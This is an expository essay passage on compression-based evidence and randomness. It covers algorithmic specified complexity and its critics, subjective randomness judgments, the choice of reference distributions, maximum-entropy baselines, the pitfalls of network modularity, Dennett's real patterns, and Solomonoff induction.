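A large saving is much stronger evidence against P than for Q. If a coin lands on heads 70 percent of the time, a code that assumes 60 percent heads (Q) saves an average of 88 bits over 1,000 flips compared with a code that assumes a fair coin (P). That is overwhelming evidence against fairness, but the 60 percent model is also wrong. A code that assumes 70 percent heads saves another 31 bits on average, enough to refute the 60 percent model at odds of two billion to one.

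The bound limits the probability of a large saving if P is true. It is not the probability that P is true given the saving, which also depends on how plausible P and its rivals were beforehand. A saving of 20 bits multiplies the odds of Q against P by about a million. If Q was initially a billion times less probable than P, it is still about a thousand times less probable. Any third hypothesis needs its own calculation. Grünwald accordingly defends short descriptions as a strategy for predicting well from limited data, and says the simple models it selects are often not true.

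This limit decides a dispute outside statistics. In the 2010s Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks developed a measure called algorithmic specified complexity. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause produced certain features of living things. The measure is

ASC(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|C),

where P is a chance hypothesis and C, the context, is background knowledge that the description may use. Apart from the context, this is the randomness deficiency. They proved that, under P, it reaches k bits with probability at most 2^(−k). That is the no-hypercompression inequality with the shortest program as the learner's code, and it is correct as long as C doesn't depend on x.

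Ruling out P does not establish that a string was designed. The string that repeats 0001 for 10,000 bits has a specified complexity of more than 9,600 bits relative to a fair coin, but a four-state mechanism running in a loop will produce it. Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit made a similar objection to an earlier version of Dembski's measure in *Synthese* in 2011. They proposed measuring essentially the length of a string minus its Kolmogorov complexity, and observed that simple computational processes generate strings that score highly. A short description is also what one would expect from a natural law, and Sean Devine noted in *Zygon* in 2014 that Dembski's procedure rules out natural laws before it rules out chance.

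The critics are right. To use the measure against evolution, P would have to be the distribution that mutation and selection produce over the history of a lineage, and nobody can calculate that for a complex organ. A calculation that assumes the parts come together uniformly at random will give an enormous value, but it refutes a hypothesis that no biologist holds. Anyone who chooses the context C after seeing the organism must also count the bits needed to specify that choice, as with any other choice of code.

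### How people judge randomness

Psychology teachers like to ask students which sequence of coin flips is more random, HHTHTHTT or HHHHHHHH. Most pick HHTHTHTT, and the teacher then explains that both have the same probability. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, think that the students are answering a different and more useful question, namely what kind of process produced the sequence. They define the subjective randomness of a sequence X as

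random(X) = log (P(X|random)/P(X|regular)).

With a fair coin as the random process and base-2 logarithms, this equals the saving with its sign reversed, and the "regular" process corresponds to the learner's code. Kolmogorov complexity could define "regular", but Griffiths and Tenenbaum consider it too permissive as a model of people. Their example is a generator of the same type as RANDU, which has a very short program but produces output that hardly anyone could tell from coin flips.

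They therefore looked for simpler definitions of regularity. An older measure by the psychologists Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold divides a sequence into runs of identical flips, which count one point each, and alternating stretches, which count two. The score is the lowest total that any such division gives. TTTHHHTHTH scores 4, with one point each for TTT and HHH and two for THTH. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had shown that this score is proportional to their own measure if the regular process picks a short motif, repeats it for a while and then switches to another. The score is in effect a code length for a very limited computer.

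Adding memory to that computer lets it recognise other patterns. One kind of memory lets it detect mirror symmetry, as in THTHHTHT, and another lets it detect exact duplication, as in HHHTHHHT. To find out which patterns people use, Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed 40 MIT undergraduates all 128 sequences of eight flips, counting a sequence and its heads-tails reversal as one. The students judged whether each sequence came from a fair coin or from some non-random process. Half saw the eight flips together on a screen, and the other half saw them one at a time, for 0.3 seconds each.

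The model with all the patterns correlated at 0.83 with the share of students who called a sequence random when they saw it whole, and at 0.77 when they saw it flip by flip. When students saw whole sequences, every added pattern improved the fit significantly. In the flip-by-flip condition, duplication still improved the fit but symmetry did not, which makes sense because a mirror image is harder to notice when the flips appear one at a time. Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted the models to the same answers they used to measure the correlations, so the correlations are somewhat inflated, although the significance tests do allow for the extra parameters. They also conclude that human working memory operates like a queue, in which the oldest item comes out first, but twenty students per condition is too small a sample to support that conclusion well.

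Dessalles (2008), in *Simplicity Theory*, extends the comparison from coin flips to whatever people find surprising or worth telling. An event is unexpected, in his theory, if it is simpler to describe than to generate:

U = C_w − C.

C_w is the number of bits needed to set everything that had to happen for the event to occur, and C is the length of the shortest description available to the observer. If a stranger reaches your house by chance after five junctions with three onward roads each, C_w is 5 × log₂ 3, or 7.9 bits. In a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49, every draw takes 23.7 bits to generate. Most draws take about as many bits to describe, so their unexpectedness, U = C_w − C, is near zero. If an observer can describe 1-2-3-4-5-6 in 6 bits, U for that draw is almost 18 bits.

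Dessalles then defines the probability that an event appears to people to have had, after it happens, as 2^(−U). These numbers can add up to more than 1, partly because his descriptions don't form a prefix code. He accepts this, and notes that two unremarkable lottery draws can both have a probability close to 1. The numbers are easier to understand as something like p-values, which don't have to add up to 1 either. If all outcomes are equally probable, the counting argument behind the compressor test shows that a surprise of U bits or more occurs with probability below 2^(1−U), which is only one bit weaker than the bound for prefix codes.

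That bound holds only if the description language is fixed before the event, and stories about coincidences often break this condition. Abraham Lincoln was elected to Congress in 1846 and to the presidency in 1860, and John F. Kennedy was elected to Congress in 1946 and to the presidency in 1960. Each match in the last two digits of a year saves at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If somebody found the match by searching a thousand facts about the two men, specifying which fact matches takes about 10 bits, which is more than the match saves.

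## The choice of reference distribution

String A, the 1,000 flips with 700 heads in no particular order, takes 886 bits in the code that states the number of heads and then the position. String B also has 700 heads, but it consists of the block HHHHHHHTTT repeated 100 times. A code for repeating strings can state the period in 5 bits, which leaves room for periods up to 32, and then the ten flips of the block, so B takes 15 bits. (A learner prepared to use either code needs one more bit to say which, but we can ignore it here.)

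The baseline for measuring how much structure these two codes capture could be a fair coin, a coin that lands on heads 70 percent of the time, or a Markov chain, in which the probability of each flip depends on the flip before it. Suppose we copy the chain's probabilities from string B, where heads is followed by heads 6 times out of 7 and tails is followed by tails 2 times out of 3. Over many flips, this chain also produces 70 percent heads, but its runs of heads average seven flips and its runs of tails average three.

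To find a string's code length under the chain, we count each kind of transition and multiply by its cost:

| Transition | Bits each | Times in B | Average times in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 0.22 | 600 | 489 |
| Head to tail | 2.81 | 100 | 210 |
| Tail to tail | 0.58 | 200 | 90 |
| Tail to head | 1.58 | 99 | 210 |

With up to a bit more for the first flip, B takes 689 bits and A about 1,084. (The figure for A is an average over all arrangements of the 700 heads, and a particular arrangement may easily differ from it by 20 or 30 bits.) Subtracting 886 bits for A and 15 for B gives the savings:

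| Baseline | A under the baseline | Saving on A | B under the baseline | Saving on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 114 | 1,000 | 985 |
| Coin with 70% heads | 881 | −5 | 881 | 866 |
| Markov chain | 1,084 | 198 | 689 | 674 |

The strings and the learner's codes are the same in every row. Relative to the fair coin, the discovery is that A has too many heads. Relative to the 70 percent coin, there is nothing to discover, and the learner loses the few bits it uses to state the count. Relative to the Markov chain, the discovery is that A lacks long runs. A has about 420 runs in 1,000 flips, while the chain produces about 200, so A's disorder counts as a regularity relative to this more orderly baseline. The count code contains nothing about runs, but it saves 198 bits because, unlike the chain's code, it doesn't use extra bits for each switch between heads and tails.

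### How far a change of baseline can move the saving

Let P₁ and P₂ be two baselines and Q the learner's code. The saving against P₂ minus the saving against P₁ is

log₂ (Q(x)/P₂(x)) − log₂ (Q(x)/P₁(x)) = log₂ (P₁(x)/P₂(x)).

Q cancels, so the shift depends only on the data and the two baselines. Changing the baseline from the fair coin to the 70 percent coin reduces the saving on each string by the same 119 bits, because the strings have the same number of heads. Changing it from the 70 percent coin to the Markov chain increases the saving on A by 203 bits and reduces the saving on B by 193 bits.

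These shifts grow with the data. For longer strings like A, moving from the 70 percent coin to the chain adds about 0.2 bits per flip, or about 200,000 bits for a million flips. The invariance theorem doesn't limit these shifts. It guarantees only that changing the universal computer changes the complexity K(x) by at most a constant, and the randomness deficiency, −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P), also depends on −log₂ P(x), which can change by any amount when P changes. The shift stays bounded only when the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give to any data differ by at most a fixed factor, as happens with universal distributions built on different computers.

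A different baseline can reverse the order of the two strings. One such baseline tosses a fair coin to choose between two methods. On heads it makes 1,000 fair flips, and on tails it makes ten and repeats the results 100 times. String B then takes 11 bits under the baseline and string A takes 1,001. The learner uses 4 more bits than the baseline on B and 115 fewer on A, so A becomes the more remarkable string, although it has no order in it.

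### Independence and maximum entropy

In practice, people who analyse data usually choose a baseline that contains what they already know. The simplest such baseline keeps the behaviour of each variable and assumes that the variables have nothing to do with one another. If R is the joint distribution of X₁, …, Xₙ and P is the product of their separate distributions, the expected saving of a learner whose code matches R is

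D(R‖P) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

This quantity is the multi-information, which for two variables is the mutual information. Suppose 60 percent of a shop's customers buy bread and 50 percent buy butter. If the purchases were independent, 30 percent would buy both, so an observed rate of 30 percent gives no saving, however many baskets there are. If 40 percent buy both, the saving is 0.12 bits per basket.

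Multi-information also includes dependence that does not appear in any pair of variables. If we toss two fair coins and place a third so that the total number of heads is even, any two of the three coins are independent, but the multi-information is 1 bit because the first two determine the third.

Independence is a special case of a more general recipe. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, writes prior knowledge as a list of averages, dᵢ, that certain properties of the data, fᵢ(x), should have. Of all the distributions with those averages, he takes the one with the highest entropy. It always has the form

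P(x) = 2^(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z,

where the numbers λᵢ make the averages come out right and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

De Bie gives two reasons for this choice. First, any other distribution with the same averages has lower entropy, so using it amounts to assuming something extra about the data. Second, the code length −log₂ P(x) has the same average for every source that satisfies the constraints, because it equals log₂ Z minus the sum of the terms λᵢfᵢ(x), and the average of that depends only on the averages dᵢ. Since P is one of these sources, the average code length must equal the entropy H(P). No other code can guarantee a lower average, since the source might be P. For a source R that satisfies the constraints, the greatest possible expected saving is H(P) − H(R).

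All three baselines for the coin strings fit this recipe. With no constraints, the result is the fair coin. Fixing the average number of heads at 700 gives the 70 percent coin, and also fixing how often neighbouring flips are both heads gives the Markov chain, apart from small effects at the two ends. Each constraint lowers the entropy, from 1,000 bits to 881 and then to about 690. A string that exactly meets the constraints has a code length equal to the entropy, so adding true facts about a string to the baseline can only reduce the saving. This is why B's saving falls from row to row. A's saving rises in the last row because the chain's constraint on neighbouring flips holds for B but not for A.

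A soft constraint fixes only an average, as the 70 percent coin does, while a hard constraint excludes all data that don't meet it exactly. The hard version of "700 heads" gives equal probability to every string with exactly 700 heads, and A then takes 876 bits instead of 881. This difference is small, but in a network model with one constraint for each node, it can grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

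Giuffrida and colleagues construct e-values for tests between two maximum-entropy models. Their running example is a pair of groups with yes-or-no outcomes. The baseline fixes only the total number of successes, and the alternative fixes the number in each group. Suppose 18 of 20 patients recover with a new drug and 14 of 20 recover without it. If all pairs of group counts are equally probable in advance, encoding the data under the alternative takes 8.8 bits for the two counts and 22.8 for which patients recovered, or 31.6 in total.

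That saves 8.4 bits against a fair coin, which takes 40, but most of the saving arises because most patients recover with or without the drug. The baseline with a known total uses 5.6 bits for the total of 32 and 26.2 for which patients recovered. Against this baseline, the saving is 0.2 bits, an e-value of only 1.16, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the drug. Giuffrida and colleagues also prove that an e-value for hard constraints remains valid for soft ones, which is useful because the best e-value for soft constraints is usually too difficult to calculate.

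### Patterns that an analyst doesn't expect

De Bie developed his method for data mining, where programs that search databases for patterns tend to return thousands that the analyst could have predicted. In one of his examples, the data are a table of 0s and 1s, such as customers by products, and the analyst knows every row and column total. The maximum-entropy baseline then treats the cells as independent. Each cell has its own probability of being 1, which is higher for customers and products with larger totals.

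A pattern, which De Bie calls a tile, is a set of rows and a set of columns with a 1 wherever they cross. Its information content is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities that its cells are 1. Ten customers who all bought the same five products make a tile of 50 cells. If each cell had a 90 percent chance of being 1, the tile carries 7.6 bits, and at 10 percent it carries 166. Stating which rows and columns form the tile takes the same number of bits in both cases. Under De Bie's code, that description length depends on the number of rows plus the number of columns, so a large tile has a short description compared with the number of cells it covers.

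Someone who has been told about the tile needs no more bits for its cells, so the saving is the tile's information content minus the number of bits needed to state it. De Bie instead ranks tiles by the ratio of the two, which can give a different order. A tile that carries 20 bits and takes 2 to state has a higher ratio than one that carries 200 and takes 50, but it saves only 18 bits instead of 150. He uses the ratio because people can absorb only so many patterns, so they want the most information per bit they read. The ratio is sensible for writing a summary, but it is a poor measure of how far the data depart from the baseline.

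Before De Bie, data miners often tested patterns by shuffling the table many times while keeping the row and column totals fixed. A thousand shuffles can't establish a probability below about one in a thousand, whereas De Bie's formula gives probabilities of any size directly. But the formula preserves the totals only on average, and De Bie notes that it can't replace shuffling when the totals must be exact.

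### Communities in random networks

Researchers who study networks often want to find communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. The most popular score for a division into groups is modularity. If the network has L links, and group s contains l_s of them and has nodes whose numbers of links add up to d_s, the modularity is

M = Σ (l_s/L − (d_s/2L)²),

where the sum runs over the groups. The subtracted term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if we rewired the network at random and let every node keep its number of links. For two triangles joined by a single link, the division into triangles scores 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.36.

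The score contains a sensible baseline, but people search for the division with the highest score, and a random network has a great many possible divisions. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral consider networks of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2 percent chance of a link. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. The highest-scoring division typically puts about 36 inside each, well over half of the network's links in total. The links in these groups are real, but another random network generated the same way would have different groups.

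*Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) reports that a search of a random network found a division with a modularity of 0.391, higher than the 0.333 for the true division of a network built with real communities.

Maximising modularity goes wrong here because it leaves out the bits needed to say which nodes belong to which group. In the network of Guimerà and colleagues, a code with separate link densities inside and between the seven groups saves about 380 bits on the links. But specifying each node's group takes about 530 bits, so the full description is about 150 bits longer than one without groups. Leaving out those 530 bits is the same mistake as trying a thousand codes and reporting only the best.

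The network scientist Tiago Peixoto has criticised modularity on these grounds and prefers to fit a stochastic block model, in which the probability of a link between two nodes depends on their groups. The best division gives the shortest description of the groups and the network together, so a group is kept only if it shortens that total description.

Modularity also has the opposite fault of missing small communities in large networks. Merging two groups with l links between them changes the modularity by l/L − d₁d₂/(2L²), which is positive whenever l exceeds d₁d₂/(2L). If d₁ and d₂ are both 20 and a single link joins the groups, merging them raises the score once the network has more than 200 links, however tightly knit each group is. This happens because the baseline lets every node link to every other node, so the expected number of links between two small groups falls below one in a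 large network.

Defenders of modularity accept most of these facts. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats them as reasons to interpret the results cautiously and refine the method, not to abandon it. *Hypermodularity and community detection in hypergraphs* (2024) extends the score to links that join more than two nodes. It reports no value above 0.2 in random networks with such links and suggests 0.2 as a rough threshold for strong communities. But a fixed threshold doesn't work for ordinary networks. The random network that scored 0.391 would easily pass it, and according to Guimerà and colleagues, the highest score in a random network depends on the numbers of nodes and links.

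A better reply is to search the random networks as thoroughly as the real one. In *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble*, Arthur (2026) picks a maximum-entropy baseline and the kind of structure to look for, such as two groups. He then finds the division of the observed network that scores best on a measure that corrects some of modularity's faults, and compares it with the best-scoring divisions of many networks drawn from the baseline.

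Comparing a network with a random baseline can give a different answer from finding its shortest description. Arthur tried both methods on a famous network of friendships in a karate club that split after a quarrel between its instructor and its president. The shortest description has no groups. In that description, the friendships are random apart from how many each member has. But when Arthur drew 1,000 networks from that baseline, none divided into two groups as sharply as the club did.

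The two results are compatible. Naming the division is a safe way to correct for the search, but it takes about one bit per member, which is a lot for a small club. Comparing the best division with other best divisions corrects for the search without using those bits, so it can detect weaker structure. Arthur also tried several other patterns on the club, which needs its own correction, but a few patterns add only two or three bits.

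On a network of links between political blogs, the shortest description has 19 groups, although one would expect two main camps. Arthur finds the 19 groups hard to interpret without more information about the blogs. He also generated a random network from a baseline that gives each blog two coordinates and makes the probability of a link depend on them. The shortest description of that network had 15 groups, which he considers most likely spurious, or at least very hard to interpret. But they need not be spurious, because the generated network differs from a random network with fixed numbers of links, and a block model can only represent a gradual change in coordinates by dividing it into many groups.

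Arthur's stricter baselines show most clearly how much the answer depends on P. With about 16 coordinates per blog, the random networks split into two camps as sharply as the real one, so the test detects no communities. He points out that the baseline already contains the communities, so this result doesn't mean there are none. He also cites a study of a phone network by Paul Expert and colleagues, in which the communities were geographic regions when the baseline fixed how many links each node has, but language groups when it also made calls between nearby places more likely.

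Dividing a network requires a baseline only for some purposes. A sociologist who infers that club members prefer their own faction has to consider whether the pattern of ties could have arisen at random. An engineer who splits a circuit between two chips doesn't, because the aim is just to have few wires cross between them.

### Adding each regularity to the baseline

If a regularity disappears once the baseline contains it, we can use that to search for the next one. We first encode the data with the code for the current baseline P. If P is right, the encoded message looks like fair coin flips. If some other code can shorten the message by k bits, the two codes together describe the data in k bits fewer than P does, so finding a pattern in the message means finding a saving against P. We then add the pattern to the baseline, encode the data again, and search the new message for another.

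Daniel Burfoot has proposed a procedure of this kind that replaces each item of data with its percentile under the model. He does this because the encoded message shrinks as the model improves, which makes it hard to tell which bits belong to which item. There is always exactly one percentile per item, and if the model is right, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a model of daily temperatures ignores the seasons, for example, the percentiles will be mostly high in July and mostly low in January, which shows that the model should take the seasons into account.

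On string B, a learner might start from the fair coin and first detect the excess of heads, and the 70 percent coin saves 119 bits. It might next detect the long runs, and the Markov chain saves another 193. Finally, it might detect that every run of heads has exactly seven flips and every run of tails exactly three, and the repeating code saves another 674. Apart from rounding, the three savings add up to the 985 bits that the repeating code saves against the fair coin, because each intermediate baseline's code length is subtracted in one saving and added in the next.

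However, how much of the saving is credited to each regularity depends on the order in which the learner discovers them. A learner who notices the repetition first saves all 985 bits, and noticing the excess of heads then saves nothing more, because the repeated block already implies it. So the number of bits that the excess of heads saves in string B is defined only relative to what the baseline already contained.

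As in any other search, the description of what each round adds counts toward the total code length. The search also has no definite stopping point, because a residue that has passed every test so far may still have a short program that nobody has found.

De Bie's method runs a similar loop with a person in it. When he selects a set of tiles, each new tile gets credit only for cells that the earlier tiles don't cover. Always taking the tile with the best ratio of new information to description length yields at least 63 percent of the information that any set with the same total description length could convey. Later versions change the baseline. *Explainable Subgraphs with Surprising Densities* (2020), which looks for unexpectedly dense or sparse groups in networks, updates the distribution that represents the analyst's beliefs whenever the analyst learns of a pattern, so repeating the pattern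 would convey nothing.

### Whether patterns depend on the observer

If a pattern can stop counting as soon as somebody learns it, we can ask whether patterns are really in the data. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that they are. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) discusses six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all as a row of black squares on white, with different amounts of noise. The bit map, Dennett's term for a list of every dot's colour, takes 900 bits. In his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. His reference distribution is therefore a fair coin flip for each dot.

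Dennett describes a noisy picture as the squares plus a list of the dots that break the pattern. This saves bits only when the noise is light. Each exception takes about 10 bits to name, so a picture with a quarter of its dots wrong would need more than 2,200 bits. Stating the number of exceptions and then which of the possible arrangements they form, as in the code for string A, takes only about 735 bits, so the squares are still a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. If half of the dots are wrong, the squares no longer save any bits.

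Dennett uses a fixed baseline mainly because observers differ while the data stay the same. Expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance and novices can't, although both see the same board. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss, and Dennett says these "would be there all along, but just invisible to us". His baseline, the bit map, also favours no picture over any other. A short name for one picture, such as F, doesn't count as a more efficient description, because he requires a system that can name every possible picture.

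But the bit map is not entirely neutral, because it depends on the format of the data. If we scan the picture in which noise has obliterated the squares at ten times the resolution in each direction, every dot becomes a block of 100 identical pixels. The new bit map has 90,000 bits, but a description that gives the colour of each block needs only about 900. The picture of pure noise now contains a real pattern, that the dots are square, which accounts for 99 percent of its bit map. In the original scan, this fact was part of the format.

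De Bie takes the opposite view because structure that follows from what the analyst already knows is often so abundant that it hides everything else. Nearly every text, photograph or sales table can be encoded in fewer bits than its bit map, so Dennett's criterion doesn't help anyone decide where to look. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* gives Dennett's idea a more Kantian reading, in which learners extract patterns from their own sensory data and the world of common sense reflects the structure of those data. For such a learner, or for a language model trained on most of the internet, the useful baseline is what it could predict before the new data arrived.

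Current knowledge is a poor baseline for defining what exists, however, because string B keeps repeating after somebody notices that it repeats. And if each observer may pick any baseline, an absurd one will make anything look remarkable, as when someone calculates the chance that the parts of an organ came together at random. Burfoot (2011) avoids the issue in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* by proposing to judge rival theories by how far they compress the same large database without loss. This comparison needs no baseline, since P cancels when two codes describe the same data.

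Dennett's criterion is about whether the data have structure, and De Bie's is about whether that structure is new to somebody. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate these two questions. Both criteria require a choice of P, but given P, the code and the data, the saving is the same whoever calculates it.

Dennett allows the observer's interests to influence the choice among real patterns. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Relative to Jones's pattern, Brown has made a discovery, and his description of the data may well be shorter. Jones can still reply that his pattern takes little work to use, and that he is getting just as rich by placing more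 bets.

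## The universal distribution

A learner who picks a code after seeing the data has to name it, which takes log₂ (1/wᵢ) bits for code Qᵢ if the weights wᵢ add up to at most 1. The learner can avoid picking one by mixing them all:

Q(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …

Because no term is negative, Q(x) is at least wᵢQᵢ(x). On any data, the mixture therefore needs at most log₂ (1/wᵢ) more bits than any code Qᵢ on the list, including the best one for that data. A longer list covers more kinds of data but leaves smaller weights for the codes. Solomonoff proposed putting every program on the list, which would let everyone start from the same distribution, whatever their data.

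### Random programs

Suppose we flip a fair coin and feed the results to a universal computer as its program. A particular program p of length L(p) comes up with probability 2^(−L(p)), so the probability that the computer prints x and halts is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs that print x. This is the universal distribution. On a computer that runs the 344-bit program for the repeated 0001 string, m gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−344), while a fair coin gives it 2^(−10,000).

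The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, connects m to Kolmogorov complexity:

−log₂ m(x) = K(x), up to a constant.

The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum that defines m(x), so −log₂ m(x) can't exceed K(x). To bound K(x) from above, we can run all programs in parallel, which gives a lower bound on m(x) that rises as more of them halt. Each time this bound reaches a higher power of two, 2^(−k), we reserve a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords for x contribute at most m(x) to the sum in Kraft's inequality, so the total over all strings stays within the limit of 1. The shortest codeword for x has fewer than −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. A fixed program can decode these codewords, so K(x) is at most −log₂ m(x) plus a constant.

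If many long programs print the same string, some shorter program must therefore print it too. For example, if 2^100 different programs of 1,000 bits print a string, m gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−900), so some program of at most about 900 bits also prints it.

### Predicting a sequence

For prediction, Solomonoff used a version of m, written M, for data that keep arriving. The computer prints its output bit by bit while it reads random input, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Solomonoff induction predicts that the next bit after x is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x).

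M is also a mixture over all distributions that a program can approximate from below, and these include every computable one. Let μ be a computable source, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. With suitable weights,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x),

so the code based on M needs at most K(μ) bits more than the code based on the true source. This holds for every sequence of every length. A learner who knows nothing about μ pays at most K(μ) extra bits over a thousand observations, and no more than that over a billion.

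A limit on extra bits is also a limit on prediction errors. The expected number of extra bits is the expected sum, over all predictions, of the relative entropy between the true probabilities of the next bit and the predicted ones. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the predicted probability is q, that relative entropy is at least (2/ln 2)(p − q)² bits. The expected sum of the squared errors (p − q)² is therefore at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, as Solomonoff proved in 1978. For a source with a 100-bit program, the sum is at most 35, so on average the prediction is off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence is. The bound does not restrict when those errors occur.

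Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the code length under M grows by at least one bit. If the source is deterministic, the total code length is at most about K bits, where K is the complexity of the whole infinite sequence. A learner who always guesses the more probable bit therefore makes at most about K wrong guesses.

Vitányi and Li give the example of a sequence in which the digits of π alternate with random decimal digits. The predicted probability approaches 1 for each correct digit of π and 1/10 for each possible random digit. Such convergence has probability one under the true source, but it can fail on some sequences. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed in 2007 that, for some versions of M, these exceptions include Martin-Löf random sequences.

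Predicting with the whole mixture can give different probabilities from predicting with its most probable member. Suppose a coin lands on heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the 1/3 hypothesis has probability 2/3. That hypothesis alone predicts heads with probability 1/3, while the mixture predicts it with probability 4/9. For sequences, −log₂ M(x) can also differ from the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Péter Gács proved that this difference can become arbitrarily large as strings get longer, although it never exceeds the complexity of the string's length by more than a constant.

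### Why m cannot be the baseline

Although m is a good starting point, it is not a useful reference distribution, because no data contain any regularity when measured against it. The code length of x under m is K(x) up to a constant, and the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so the ideal saving is a constant. Any computable code Q saves at most about K(Q) bits against m, and describing Q takes that many bits. For example, the repeating code saves 985 bits on string B against a fair coin, but no learner can save more than a constant on that string against m.

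This happens because m already contains every computable regularity. Vitányi and Li note the consequence that every string is random with respect to m.

The values m(x) add up to less than 1 because some programs never halt, so m is not strictly a probability distribution. Similarly, M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x) because some programs stop producing output after x. m is also not computable, because computing it would give K to within a constant.

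In 1976, Levin found a rigorous counterpart by proving that there are genuine probability distributions over infinite binary sequences relative to which every sequence is random. These distributions are called neutral measures. Every sequence is random in the sense that a universal randomness test with access to the measure gives no sequence a score above a fixed bound. The proof resembles a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to calculate the measure.

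No computable distribution P can be neutral. A program can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that has probability at most one half under P. The first n bits then take at least n bits in the code for P, but a short program can print them when given n and P, so the randomness deficiency of this diagonal sequence relative to P grows by nearly one bit per symbol.

So m should be the learner's code rather than the baseline. Against a baseline P, it saves −log₂ P(x) − K(x) bits, up to a constant. This is less than the randomness deficiency by at most about K(P) bits, so for a simple baseline such as the fair coin, no other code can do much better on any data.

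### Ideal minimum description length

The same distribution can also weigh hypotheses. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is proportional to w(H) × Pr(D|H), where w(H) is its prior probability, meaning its probability before the data. The most probable hypothesis is the one that minimises

−log₂ w(H) − log₂ Pr(D|H).

Ideal minimum description length, as Vitányi and Li define it, instead minimises

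K(H) + K(D|H),

the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis plus that of the shortest program for the data given the hypothesis. If the prior is m, the coding theorem makes K(H) equal to −log₂ w(H) up to a constant. The two methods then agree if K(D|H) is also close to −log₂ Pr(D|H), which requires the data to be typical of the hypothesis, with a small randomness deficiency relative to it.

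Without that condition, ideal minimum description length can fail on easy problems. Suppose a coin lands on heads 1,000 times and is either fair or two-headed. The data take 1,000 bits under the fair coin and none under the two-headed one, so with equal priors, Bayes's rule gives the two-headed coin nearly all the posterior probability. But K(D|H) is about the same for both hypotheses, because a short program can print 1,000 heads without using the hypothesis. Vitányi and Li therefore admit only hypotheses for which the data are typical, which excludes the fair coin.

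They show that, for admissible hypotheses, the two totals differ by at most the number of bits needed to describe the prior and the distribution that H gives to the data. If both are simple, the two methods select hypotheses of nearly equal probability. If H is very complex, the guarantee is weak.

Bayesian inference and ideal minimum description length can still disagree when a true hypothesis produces untypical data. For example, a fair coin could land on heads 1,000 times in a row. A Bayesian whose prior favoured the fair coin by more than 2^1,000 to 1 would still believe the coin was fair, while ideal minimum description length would choose the two-headed coin, because it selects a hypothesis that would typically generate the data, which may not be the one that actually generated them.

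Vitányi and Li also warn against counting only the exceptions to a hypothesis instead of all the data. Suppose the data are the entries of an English dictionary and the hypotheses are grammars. A grammar that allows every string of letters is very short and has no exceptions, so it scores best, although it contains no information about English. Using the full code length avoids this mistake because the trivial grammar doesn't shorten the encoding of the words.

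### The argument for an objective prior

Advocates of Solomonoff induction go further and claim that m (or M, for sequences) is an objective prior for every problem of induction. They argue that any pattern a learner could exploit is computable, so a mixture over all programs leaves out nothing that matters. The weights depend on program length, not on anyone's opinions about the subject. By the invariance theorem, changing the universal computer changes code lengths by at most a constant. The predictions also converge to the truth for every computable source. If all this is right, it also seems to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

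The premise about computability is doubtful as a claim about nature, since nobody has shown that nature produces only computable patterns. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, prefers to read it as a claim about learners, who can use only methods that can be carried out. The limit on extra bits then becomes a comparison between methods, in which M does nearly as well as any computable predictor on every sequence, including those that no computable source produced. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly in the 1930s, arguing that it succeeds if any method can.

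But it is strange that a method nobody can carry out wins this comparison. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the diagonal sequence in 1963 to argue against Carnap's inductive logic, and his argument applies here too. The diagonal sequence for any computable predictor is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly, while the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. Therefore, no computable method can stay within a fixed number of bits of every other computable method.

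This argument fails for M only because M is uncomputable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that M's predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. A program can produce steadily improving lower bounds on M(x), but a prediction is a ratio of two such values. The program's estimates of the ratio eventually converge, but they may become less accurate along the way, and nothing indicates when to stop. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

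### The choice of machine

The constant in the invariance theorem can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits and builds a computer that prints it when the program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the computer passes the rest to an ordinary universal computer. The modified computer is still universal, and every other string's shortest program is only one bit longer. But the random string's probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary computer to above one half on the modified one.

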